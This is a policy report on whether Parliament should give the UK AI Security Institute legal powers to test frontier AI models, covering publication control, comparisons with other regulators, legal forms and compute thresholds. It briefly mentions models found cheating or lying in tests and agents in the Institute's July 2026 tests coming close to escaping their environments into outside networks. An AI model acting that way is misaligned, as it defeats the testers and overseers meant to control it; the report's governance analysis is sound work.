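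In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), recalled that Britain's early factory laws achieved little because the state lacked "the capability to enforce them", until Parliament created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors in 1833. He concluded that a country needs expert institutions as well as laws. That is true, but those inspectors could also enter mills, make rules and punish owners as magistrates. The AI Security Institute has to ask permission to test models, so the inspectorate is an odd precedent for it.

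### Who decides what the public reads

An institute that depends on developers' goodwill may also soften what it publishes. This is hard to prove because readers don't see what was cut. The Institute's access agreements with developers don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether a company may delay, edit or veto a report.

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. It disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. METR added that no other report on its website had required this. So OpenAI gave deeper access and got more control over publication in return. The Institute may have negotiated better terms, but outsiders cannot check.

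The Institute's early publications tended not to name the models tested. When it published results for five models in May 2024, it identified them only by colour. Its December 2025 trends report compared two models whose safeguards differed greatly in strength, without naming either. There is a good reason for this, because naming the weaker model would help attackers choose a target. But a company with weak safeguards would also ask for anonymity, which prevents customers from avoiding its products.

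The record in 2026 is much better. The study of cheating named all five models it tested. The August incident report named Mythos 5 and embarrassed both Anthropic and the Institute. According to Constantin, the Institute also found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours. This finding is weaker evidence of independence, because a developer is less likely to mind a report that its products are capable than one that its safeguards fail or its model lies.

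Anthropic probably didn't withhold Mythos 5.1 in retaliation for the incident report. But whoever drafts the Institute's next critical report can't be sure how the company will react, and may soften the criticism even if the company would never have retaliated. A legal right to test the next model would remove most of that worry.

Ministers can influence publication too. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) says that Burnham asked the Institute to publish its November letter about the growing risks. A less willing Prime Minister might have kept the letter private, and compelled access to models would not change that. Parliament could require the Institute to publish its findings, with redactions only for security, whether or not it also gave the Institute a right to test models. Without any new law, ministers could start by publishing the terms on which developers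 share their models.

### The National Cyber Security Centre

Britain already separates advice from punishment in cybersecurity. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helps organisations defend themselves and recover from attacks, but it can't fine them. Sector regulators enforce the rules for essential services, and the NCSC gives technical advice.

The NCSC takes the fear of sanctions seriously. In 2023 it signed a memorandum with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, which can fine a company for losing people's data. The NCSC promised not to pass on anything an organisation had told it in confidence without first seeking that organisation's consent. The regulator agreed that cooperating with the NCSC could count towards a lower penalty. These terms suggest that both bodies thought companies would speak less freely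 to a regulator.

But many of the companies that confide in the NCSC are also legally required to report serious incidents to a regulator, so it doesn't rely on goodwill alone. Trust hasn't produced enough reports either. In January 2025 the Home Office proposed requiring ransomware victims to report attacks, partly because so many weren't doing so.

The comparison with the NCSC also makes voluntary testing look better than it should. The NCSC and a company that has been hacked both want the hackers out, whereas a developer a week from launch may hope that the testers find nothing.

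### Air accident investigators

Inspectors from the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which investigates crashes and serious incidents in Britain, have the legal power to enter sites, seize wreckage and flight recorders, and require witnesses to answer questions. Obstructing them is a crime. But their only legal purpose is to prevent future accidents, and the law forbids them to assign blame or liability. The Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines, and the police investigate crimes.

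In 2015 a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham air show and killed 11 people. Sussex Police later asked the High Court for some of the accident investigators' material to use in a criminal investigation. The court released cockpit footage but withheld the pilot's statements to the accident investigators, largely because disclosure might make witnesses in future cases less frank.

The Air Accidents Investigation Branch is the most useful comparison for Parliament because it has the power to obtain evidence but not to punish people for what the evidence reveals. It can publish its reports without an airline's permission. It can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, but the organisations that receive them must reply and explain what they are doing.

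The weakness of the comparison is that investigators arrive after a crash, when the airline can no longer avoid the event by being unhelpful. The Institute would be asking for a product that a company hasn't launched, and its report could spoil the launch. Aviation also has a separate regulator that must certify an aircraft design before passengers fly in it, which is partly why investigators can be so gentle. Metreweli compared AI testing with aviation and pharmaceuticals, both industries where a regulator can refuse approval.

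### Bank supervisors

Bank supervision is the best evidence that close cooperation can survive sanctions. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, can demand information, appoint outside experts to examine a bank, and impose fines. Its staff also meet senior bankers regularly and see confidential plans. Its rules require firms to be open and cooperative, and to volunteer anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know.

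Its predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, enforced a similar rule. In 2013 it fined two companies in the Prudential insurance group a total of £30 million because the group had failed to tell it in good time about a plan to buy AIA, a large Asian insurer. The regulator had learned of the plan from the press. An AI developer that kept quiet about a forthcoming model would be doing something fairly similar, and the Institute could currently only complain.

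Supervisors with the power to impose sanctions can still be too soft. A 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by David Beim, a finance professor, found that the New York Fed's supervisors were often too deferential to the banks they oversaw. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had plenty of information from the bank and 31 open warnings against it, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not pushed hard enough to get the problems fixed. Legal powers alone therefore wouldn't guarantee that the Institute spoke bluntly about a developer it worked with every week.

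Banks also have less choice about cooperating than AI developers do. A bank needs a licence to take deposits in Britain and expects to deal with the same supervisor for decades, whereas a frontier developer needs no licence. Supervision is also easier for banks to accept because supervisors have established measures of a bank's health, such as how much capital it holds, while AI testers are still arguing about what their scores mean.

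### A power held in reserve

Parliament could leave voluntary testing in place and give a minister or regulator the power to demand a model only when a developer refuses. *Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, provides a theoretical basis for this approach. It argues that regulators do best when they start with persuasion but have severe penalties available, because people cooperate more when they know that refusing will lead to penalties. On this view, a well-designed reserve power might rarely be used.

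The events of 2026 suggest that such a power can change behaviour, although not in a way that helped Britain. In early June the White House issued an executive order asking for a "voluntary" early look at powerful models. The export restrictions on Anthropic's models followed ten days later. RUSI calls the restrictions a reminder that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". By September Anthropic seems to have needed only a request from the White House to comply.

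RUSI also worries about the effect on companies, because the threshold for the American preview is classified and each developer has to negotiate alone with a government that has shown it can harm developers. RUSI argues that a shared standard would make it easier for them to resist political pressure. A British reserve power with published conditions might also help, though more with resisting pressure to match a competitor's timetable than pressure from the White House.

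A threat is much less useful if nobody believes it. After the phone-hacking scandal, Parliament passed a law in 2013 that could have made newspapers pay both sides' legal costs in many cases if they didn't join an approved regulator. Ministers never brought that provision into force, most national newspapers stayed outside the approved system, and Parliament repealed the provision in 2024. A power over AI developers could easily fail in the same way if ministers were visibly afraid to use it, and Reynolds's comments suggest that some would be.

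Ministers may not want to create legal testing powers. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) quotes Narayan as saying that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He was talking about superintelligence, but a law that ministers hope never to use is open to the same objection.

The practical difficulty is speed. If a developer refuses three weeks before launch, and the minister must then send a notice, hear objections and wait for an appeal, the model will be released before the testers see it. The conditions for using the power would have to be simple enough to apply in days. For example, the power could become available if a developer had not supplied a suitable version by a fixed number of weeks before release. A looser test, such as whether the company had cooperated "reasonably", would invite long arguments over problems such as late access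 or a model with its filters still on. Developers would also have to announce new models to the government in advance, since the government can't demand a model it doesn't know about. This duty would have to apply all the time, but developers would only need to give a date and a description, so it shouldn't make engineers much less candid.

What the law punished would matter even more than how quickly it worked. If it punished only withholding a model, a company that had handed one over could discuss the model's faults with the Institute without increasing its legal risk. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends pairing binding rules with incentives to comply, and the data protection regulator's promise about lower penalties is a good example. A power to block releases would be harder to reconcile with candour. If a minister could stop a launch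 because of the Institute's findings, developers would have a reason to be guarded with its testers, even if the Institute itself never punished anyone.

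## What legal form should the testing body take?

The AI Security Institute is a team inside the Cabinet Office, so it has no legal existence of its own. Parliament could make it an independent body or a regulator, or leave it where it is and give any new powers to someone else. The choice matters mostly for the Institute's independence, because it affects who picks the director, who can close the Institute and who can stop it publishing. It matters much less for access to models, which would depend on a separate duty to share them.

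### The main options

| Form | Who appoints the head? | Who can direct or abolish it? | Who pays? | Can it sue or be sued? | Can it publish against ministers' wishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in a department (the Institute now) | The department | Ministers, without a vote | The department | No, claimants sue the department | No |
| Executive agency | The department | Ministers, without a vote | The department, sometimes with fees | Not normally in its own name | Only if ministers have agreed to it |
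| Statutory body at arm's length | Usually a minister picks the chair, and the board picks later chief executives | Ministers can direct it only as the Act allows, and abolition needs Parliament's approval | Government grant | Yes | Yes, if the Act says so |
| Regulator that also tests | Usually the same as for a statutory body | Usually the same as for a statutory body | Grant, or fees from companies | Yes | Usually, except for confidential information |

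A technical institute that serves a separate regulator could be a unit, an agency or a statutory body, and the answers would depend on which form it took.

An executive agency has its own chief executive and accounts, but it is less independent than these suggest. In August 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Matt Hancock, then health secretary, announced in a speech that he was closing Public Health England, a large executive agency. Making the Institute an agency might improve its management but would do little to protect it.

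The testing body could also be a non-ministerial department, like Ofgem or the Food Standards Agency. According to the Cabinet Office's *Public bodies* (2023), these departments are staffed by civil servants and usually have their own accounts and budget request to Parliament. The Food Standards Agency is a good precedent on publication because the Food Standards Act 1999 lets it publish its advice to ministers, after considering whether confidentiality outweighs the public interest. Parliament created the agency after the BSE crisis, when many people had stopped believing ministers about whether beef was safe.

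The Institute has no right to publish like the Food Standards Agency's, and it was Burnham who promised Byrne that the public would see the Institute's November letter. With such a right, the Institute could have published the letter even if Burnham had objected.

Even a statutory body isn't fully independent. Ministers normally choose the chair and set the grant, so a government that disliked the Institute's findings could appoint a less outspoken chair or cut the grant.

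### The government's own rules

The Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm’s-Length Bodies* calls new bodies a "last resort". Officials must get approval from Cabinet Office ministers and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury before anyone decides on or announces one. Dunton (2018), in *Cabinet Office updates guidance on quango creation ahead of Brexit*, counts 12 stages in the process. The Cabinet Office has been the Institute's department since July 2026, so its ministers would be judging a proposal about their own staff.

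The Institute would have a strong case for arm's-length status. The Cabinet Office's *Public bodies reform* (2022) requires existing bodies to meet at least one of three tests to stay at arm's length: performing a technical function, needing political impartiality, or needing to act independently to establish facts. The Institute plainly meets the first and third, and probably the second. After approval, the new body and its department would sign a framework agreement, which sets out the body's role and whom it answers to, according to the National Audit Office's *Central oversight of arm's-length bodies* (2021).

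ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* points out that the government already promised to make the AI Security Institute a statutory body, in its January 2025 response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Nearly two years later, it hasn't done so. The Tony Blair Institute had warned about this in 2024, citing the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was also supposed to become independent but never did. The think tank says this made the centre less effective.

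### What a founding Act would contain

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 is a useful recent model. It created ARIA, which funds ambitious scientific research that may well fail. The Act begins by establishing ARIA as a "body corporate", meaning an organisation that can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. An Act for the Institute might begin like this:

> A body corporate called the AI Security Institute is established. Its functions are to test advanced AI models for serious risks to the public, research those risks, and publish its findings.

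Most of the rest of the ARIA Act covers ARIA's relationship with ministers. A minister appoints the chair and appointed the first chief executive, but ARIA chooses later chief executives. The minister can give ARIA grants with conditions attached and require information from it. After ARIA's first ten years, the minister can also dissolve it by regulations, but only if both Houses of Parliament agree.

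Parliament shouldn't copy all of this. The Act lets ministers direct ARIA in the interests of national security, which is a narrow exception for a body that funds research in areas such as robotics and crops. Almost everything the Institute does concerns national security, so the same clause could let ministers direct nearly all of its work. The government also chose not to bring ARIA under the Freedom of Information Act. Doing the same for the Institute would make it even harder to find out which models it had received.

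The ARIA Act doesn't require companies to give ARIA anything, so a laboratory that doesn't want ARIA's funding can ignore it. If Parliament had passed an identical Act for the Institute before September 2026, Anthropic could still have lawfully launched Mythos 5.1 without sharing it with the Institute. To require access to even one model, Parliament would have to add a clause setting out who must supply what, to whom and by when, and what happens if they refuse.

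That clause wouldn't require a new body. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which decides whether medicines can go on sale, is only an executive agency. The law gives the licensing power to health ministers, and the agency's staff use it on their behalf. In the same way, a Cabinet Office minister could hold a power over AI models, and the Institute's staff could use it on the minister's behalf.

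### Should the tester also be the regulator?

ControlAI wanted the Institute itself to become the regulator. Developers would need a licence to train models above a set amount of computing power. Large data centres and companies building applications on a licensed model would need separate licences. A new AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a model to be shut down. ControlAI called this regulator "independent" but put it "under" the science department. A board inside a department would have to follow a minister's instructions unless the law said otherwise.

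The best reason to combine the jobs is that very few people can do this work. A separate regulator would have to compete with the Institute for the same experts, or make decisions about evidence that its own staff didn't fully understand. A combined body could also act faster, since it wouldn't have to write up its findings for another organisation and then explain them. There is a precedent in medicine, where the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control, which tests batches of vaccines before doctors can use them, became part of the medicines regulator, the MHRA, in 2013.

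But vaccine testers check each batch against a settled specification. AI testers don't have one, so the Institute's scientists need to be able to say that a test was badly designed or that last month's result was wrong. That would be harder if the Institute had just used the result to refuse a licence and might have to defend the refusal in court.

A combined body would also sometimes have to investigate itself. ControlAI's proposal would ban AI systems from escaping their designated environments or getting into outside networks. In July 2026, agents in the Institute's own tests did something very close to this. If the Institute had been the regulator enforcing such a ban, it would have had to investigate its own possible breach.

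The Tony Blair Institute argues that the AI Security Institute should be a statutory but purely technical body, because becoming a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted adviser. It suggests the National Data Guardian as a model. The Guardian has statutory independence from the health department and writes guidance on the use of patients' data, but leaves enforcement to the Information Commissioner's Office. It is a good example of how the law can separate advice from enforcement, but it has a small office and doesn't test anything. Contributors to the paper included employees of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. They didn't necessarily endorse all of it, but developers have an obvious interest in a tester that can't punish them.

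In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) of the Centre for the Governance of AI reach a similar conclusion, though they still want a strong regulator. They suggest keeping the Institute as a source of expertise inside government, like the National Cyber Security Centre, and having it inform an independent regulator of frontier developers. They think the case for separating the two is even stronger if the Trump administration sees foreign regulation of American models as overreach. Their view looks well judged after September 2026, when Washington was prepared to restrict even a tester with no powers.

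The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also separates expertise from authority, since it wants the government to decide which risks are acceptable. This seems the better arrangement, provided the regulator has to respond to what the testers find. Otherwise the Institute could report a dangerous model to a regulator that was too busy or too timid to act. An Act could require the regulator to reply to each serious warning in writing within a few days, and to publish the reply once it was safe.

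### Could Ofcom do it?

Parliament could give the powers to an existing regulator instead of creating one, as it did with online safety. Ritchie and colleagues describe how the government proposed a new regulator for online harms in April 2019 but later gave the job to Ofcom, which already regulated broadcasting and telecoms.

Ofcom has much of what an AI regulator would need. It is a statutory corporation, gets much of its money from fees on the industries it regulates, and has lawyers who are used to dealing with large American technology companies. Under the Online Safety Act it can demand information, commission reports from outside experts, and fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

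Even with Ofcom as the regulator, the first main online safety duties became enforceable only in March 2025, almost six years after the original proposal. Much of that time was spent debating the Act and writing codes of practice, which a frontier AI regime would probably need too. Ofcom also knows little about pathogens or hacking tools, and it already has more than 100,000 online services to regulate. It could reasonably take enforcement decisions based on the Institute's tests, but it would be poorly suited to do the testing itself.

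The Tony Blair Institute suggests that ministers could impose penalties themselves, using evidence from the AI Security Institute, until a permanent regulator is ready. It warns that this could politicise enforcement. For example, a minister hoping to announce a developer's new London office might be reluctant to fine that company.

### Licensing private testers

The state doesn't have to do all the testing. The Tony Blair Institute thinks the AI Security Institute (AISI) should mainly develop standards and methods, while developers pay for most of the routine assessments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest AISI could help write the requirements for firms that do testing for critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service could certify the firms that meet them. AISI already gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other countries' institutes use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri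 cite a government estimate that the British AI assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, although the figure covers far more than frontier models.

Private garages carry out Britain's annual MOT tests on cars, and a government agency authorises and inspects the garages. This works because the test has clear pass marks, such as a minimum depth for tyre tread. Without similar pass marks, a private AI tester would have to use a lot of judgement about a client that was paying its fees.

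Private certification can fail, as it did when the German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French manufacturer that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV said, correctly, that the manufacturer had deceived it, but a tester of frontier models also has to expect that a developer may hide something. It would help if the regulator chose the testing firm and the developer only paid.

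Private firms could take on work such as checking safeguards or auditing a developer's internal monitoring. They would be less suitable for tests that draw on secret knowledge about weapons. Such tests were one of the original reasons for having a government institute. Licensing private firms wouldn't guarantee them access, because developers could still turn them all away unless the law required developers to hire one.

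### Pay and vetting

The Institute can't match leading laboratories, which often pay experienced researchers several hundred thousand pounds a year, including shares, but the government has already made large exceptions to its pay rules. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advertisement offered £230,000 to £240,000. Its *Director AISI* advertisement, for a post it described as an equal co-leader, offered £100,000 to £162,500. Even a director at the top of that scale would have earned at least £67,500 less than the Chief Research Officer.

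Counting technical jobs as research spending seems to have been one way round the limits. A policy paper carried by The Republic of Agora (2025) recommends that the science department use this method for other technology jobs, and cites the Institute's success.

Hiring quickly has needed special permission too. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says the specialists the Institute wants are used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission, which enforces fair and open competition for civil service jobs, therefore let the Institute appoint some specialists for fixed periods after several interviews, without the usual competition. The Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists the Institute's head of testing on a 24-month approval, which isn't long for someone who has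 to build a team and earn developers' trust.

A statutory body like ARIA could avoid much of this, because its staff aren't civil servants. It could recruit under its own rules and set its own pay scales, though the Treasury would probably still want a say over the highest salaries. This freedom may be the best practical argument for making the Institute independent. A non-ministerial department wouldn't have the same freedom, because its staff are civil servants.

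The testing body couldn't sensibly skip security vetting under any legal form, because it would hold unreleased models and weapons-related test questions. Vetting can be annoyingly slow. The director's post required a security check, and the government's vetting service has aimed to complete most checks at that level in about 25 days, and most of the deeper "developed vetting" in about 95. The advertisement for the chief research officer warned that candidates who don't meet the nationality rules might wait longer.

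### Time and the courts

ARIA took almost two years to set up, even though it had no powers over companies to debate. The government announced it in February 2021, the Act passed a year later, and ARIA formally came into being in January 2023. The Tony Blair Institute expects a new regulatory function to take "several years" to set up. The new body would face its first government review about 18 to 24 months after starting work, according to the Cabinet Office's *Setting Up a New Arm’s-Length Body (ALB)*.

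Frontier models change too quickly for access to wait for all of this. If Parliament wants compelled access soon, it would do better to give the power to a minister first and reorganise the Institute afterwards. But ministers might get used to holding the power and never take the second step, as happened with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

Legal powers would also bring more judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, rationally and fairly. The Institute can already be challenged this way in its present form, but it takes few decisions that anyone would bother to challenge. A developer would have much more reason to challenge a notice ordering it to hand over a model worth billions of pounds.

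A dispute over who is covered can delay a regulator's work before it has enforced anything. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged the rules that determine which websites face the Online Safety Act's heaviest duties. The High Court dismissed the claim, but Ofcom had delayed its list of those websites because of the case. A delay of a few months is a nuisance in online safety, but for a frontier model it could easily be longer than the period before launch.

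A separate regulator would deal with most of these cases, but it couldn't keep the Institute's scientists out of them entirely, because their results would be the evidence. A developer's lawyers would ask why two sets of tests had given the same model different scores.

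## Which developers and models should a testing duty cover?

Any legal duty to share models needs a trigger, a rule that determines which models and developers it covers. The trigger has to be narrow enough for the AI Security Institute to handle the work, but broad enough to catch the most dangerous models. Every obvious trigger fails in some way, so a British law would probably need two steps. First, it could require developers to notify the government based on facts they know before training, such as how much computing power they plan to use. The Institute could then choose which of the notified models to test in full.

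### The arithmetic of a compute threshold

A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation for some large language models:

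> training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 400 billion by 15 trillion gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but well below California's of 10²⁶. The developer would have to train the model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

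Officials can check such a figure against the hardware. The Commission also accepts an estimate made by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 50 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost $48 million.

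The imaginary model is very similar to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and released in July 2024. Few people would call that a frontier model now, but a new model trained using as many operations would still exceed the EU's threshold.

### What the EU, California and New York cover

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
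| Other tests | The Commission can designate a model below the threshold | Heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Internal use | Covered if essential to a service for others, or if it affects people's rights | Large developers report their risk assessments, normally every three months | Much the same as California |
| Required connection | Someone supplies the model in the EU | None in the law's definitions | The model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state |
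| Models above the threshold in late 2026 (rough estimate) | 60 to 100 | 10 to 20 | 10 to 20 |

The EU's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) is already law. New York's version, which was amended to bring it closer to California's, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The two American laws mostly require developers to publish documents and report incidents, and neither makes them hand over a model for government testing.

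The estimates in the last row are rough because developers often don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, had found more than 30 models above the 10²⁵ threshold by June 2025. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens more would probably exceed it within months. Some of these models don't yet have to comply with the EU's rules, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models launched before August 2025 into compliance.

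Epoch AI projected that the number of models above the higher threshold would grow from "a few" in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030. If "a few" means five, the number would roughly double each year, reaching about ten in 2026. Faster investment could easily have raised the 2026 figure to 20.

Epoch AI searched for lesser-known models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP partly by checking which ones scored as well as models already known to exceed that threshold. It was therefore using capability to estimate compute, even though the EU AI Act uses compute as a proxy for capability. A regulator could instead ask the developer how much compute it used.

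The growth in these counts is a serious problem for a testing duty, because a threshold that works in 2026 could be badly out of date by 2028. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its powers began. The British institute is much bigger, but it couldn't thoroughly test 200 models either.

### How a capable model can stay under the threshold

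In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for that training, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek said the further training that turned V3 into R1 cost only $294,000.

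Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, creates a bigger gap. For example, training a model with 2 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds every threshold in the table. Its developer could have it write a trillion tokens of private training text, then train a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens that include this text. Writing the text would take about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and training the small model 1.8 × 10²⁴.

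The European Commission would count both of those amounts but not the training of the large model, so the total is 5.8 × 10²⁴, below the EU's threshold. The small model may still have gained much of the large model's hacking ability.

New York's lawmakers saw this problem, and the original bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 6953-B*, defined "knowledge distillation". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the final law instead uses California's definition of a frontier model. That definition doesn't mention distillation, which makes the law simpler to apply but leaves a large gap in its coverage of distilled models.

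A training threshold also doesn't count the computing power used to run a model. In the Institute's simulated network attacks, the strongest models were still improving after processing 100 million tokens in one attempt. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that many tokens would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly two millionths of the amount used in training. A customer could therefore get far better results from a model without noticeably affecting whether the law covers it. Running agents is also becoming easier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running them had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times.

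Training methods keep improving too. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations 32 months later, which is below both thresholds.

Compute is still useful for deciding who must notify the government. Developers plan it in advance, its use in a large data centre is hard to hide, and the largest training runs will probably keep producing many of the most capable models. But compute is a poor way to decide that a model is safe enough to ignore.

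### Money, users and designation

A revenue threshold exempts small companies, but it can also exempt a well-funded company with no product on sale. Safe Superintelligence, an American AI company, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. If it had trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, California's law would have treated it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have had to publish a safety framework or report on the risks of internal use.

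Research spending is a better measure of what a company might build. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for rules that apply to developers rather than to each model, with spending on AI research as one possible trigger. Such a rule would cover internal and distilled models without anyone counting operations. But it would also cover companies that spend heavily on harmless AI, and miss a model that a skilled newcomer built cheaply. Companies also publish their accounts after the money is spent, so the law would need to use planned spending, which is harder to verify.

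The number of British users is the weakest trigger for testing before release, because an unreleased model has no users. It would also work badly after release, because nobody can reliably count the people running an open-weight model, and a model with 50 customers may be more dangerous than one with 5 million. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to American organisations, so it would have had few or no British users.

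Designation lets a minister or regulator name the developers or models that the duty covers. The EU uses it as a backup to its compute threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a model below the threshold whose capabilities or impact are similar to those of models above it. A power like this could have brought a surprise such as R1 under the duty, though officials need to know about a model before they can name it.

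The UK's Competition and Markets Authority spent about nine months investigating Google's search business before designating it for special competition rules in October 2025. A process that slow would be useless for a single model but might be tolerable for a developer, because one decision could cover every frontier model the company built over the next few years.

### Testing a model to find out whether to test it

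Under a capability threshold, nobody would know whether the testing duty covered a new model until somebody had tested it. Such a threshold seems the natural trigger because the public presumably cares about what a model can do. But if an Act covered any model able to complete a 32-step attack on a company's network, a developer that would rather not know whether its model could do this could skip the test and truthfully say it had no evidence that the model was covered.

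The EU presumes that a model above the compute threshold has dangerous capabilities, but lets the developer argue otherwise. Developers must estimate the compute before the main training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. They can submit forecast or actual test results to show that the model won't match the most advanced ones. The burden of proof is on them, and their duties continue while the Commission decides.

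The Commission also refuses to exempt a model on the grounds that its developer has added safeguards or plans to. This is sensible, since safeguards are one of the things testers need to check.

Britain could combine notification with a quick screen. A developer would notify the government when it planned a training run above a set size, when its research spending passed a set amount, or when its own tests found a listed ability. Once the model was ready, the Institute would run its automated tests. Specialists would then test any model that came close to a danger level, and developers could launch the rest without further testing.

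If 60 models a year went through the screen and a quarter needed specialist testing, the Institute would carry out 15 full investigations a year, slightly more than its current pace of one model a month. It would also have to run more than one screen a week, so it might let developers run the standard tests on their weaker models and check a sample of the results itself.

A quick screen can miss things, so the screening level should be well below the level that would worry the government. Regulations could also require the Institute to consider the developer's forecasts and how strong its previous model was.

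A testing duty could apply above a fixed capability level or one that rises as models improve. The EU uses a rising level, defining the capabilities it is concerned about as those that "match or exceed" the most advanced models. This keeps the number of covered models manageable, but a model that could help someone make a virus last year can still do so after better ones appear. A fixed level would keep covering that model, along with a growing number of similar ones. The Institute could reasonably give these models less attention once many had the same ability, because one more would add less to the danger. It should still check for weaknesses in safeguards that make a particular model much easier to misuse.

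### Open-weight models published abroad

If a Chinese laboratory publishes a model's weights on an American website, people in Britain can download them almost immediately. The EU treats the first upload of a model for direct download in its market as supplying it there, and does not exempt open models from its systemic-risk rules. Britain would need a similar rule, because testing before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw afterwards. Exempting open models would also give developers an incentive to publish weights to avoid the duty.

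The Tony Blair Institute said in 2024 that open release had been good for research and that any restriction would need strong evidence. A short test before publication is a much smaller burden than a ban, although it would still delay researchers. If a developer ignored British law, the AI Security Institute could download the weights and test them as soon as they appeared. It would be too late to warn the developer before release, but the Institute could still warn hospitals and banks.

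The duty should fall on whoever trained the model, not the website that hosts it or a British company that builds a product on it. DWT says New York's law leaves out companies that only use, host or build on other people's models. In the EU, however, a company takes on the developer's duties if it puts a model into a product there even though the developer has clearly excluded the EU from its market. A similar rule in Britain could leave a small software firm responsible for testing a model it didn't train, when the Institute could do a better job with its own copy of the weights.

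### Training, internal use or release?

When training starts there is no finished model to test, but it is a good time for the developer to tell the Institute what it is building and when it expects to finish, so that the Institute can plan staff and computing time. California's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only begun to train a frontier model. New York goes further by requiring a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops such a model in the state.

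The institute's access should probably begin before a developer uses the model widely inside the company. OpenAI ran an alignment evaluation of GPT-6 Astra before letting staff use it, so a check at that stage is practical. The most worrying internal use is AI research that helps build the next model. The EU's rule on internal use probably wouldn't cover a model used only for this, since it wouldn't yet be essential to any outside service. California's and New York's rules would cover it, but their three-monthly summaries could arrive after the model had done most of the research.

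A testing duty for internal models would be difficult to draft, because developers make many experimental versions of a model and submitting each one would waste the developers' and the Institute's time. An Act could exempt short trials in a sealed environment and apply the duty when a developer lets a model change the company's code, run experiments without approval for each step, or work for many staff. These uses are better signs of risk than whether the company calls the model "internal".

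The developer should then give the Institute the near-final version early enough for the Institute to finish testing before release. Under California's law, letting a third party evaluate a model doesn't count as deploying it. A British Act should include the same rule, so that sending a model to the Institute doesn't count as releasing it.

### When an update needs a new test

The EU treats everything a developer does to its model after the main training run starts as part of that model's life. The developer must keep assessing the risks throughout, so it can't avoid this duty by calling a new version an update. If another company modifies the model, the Commission considers whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

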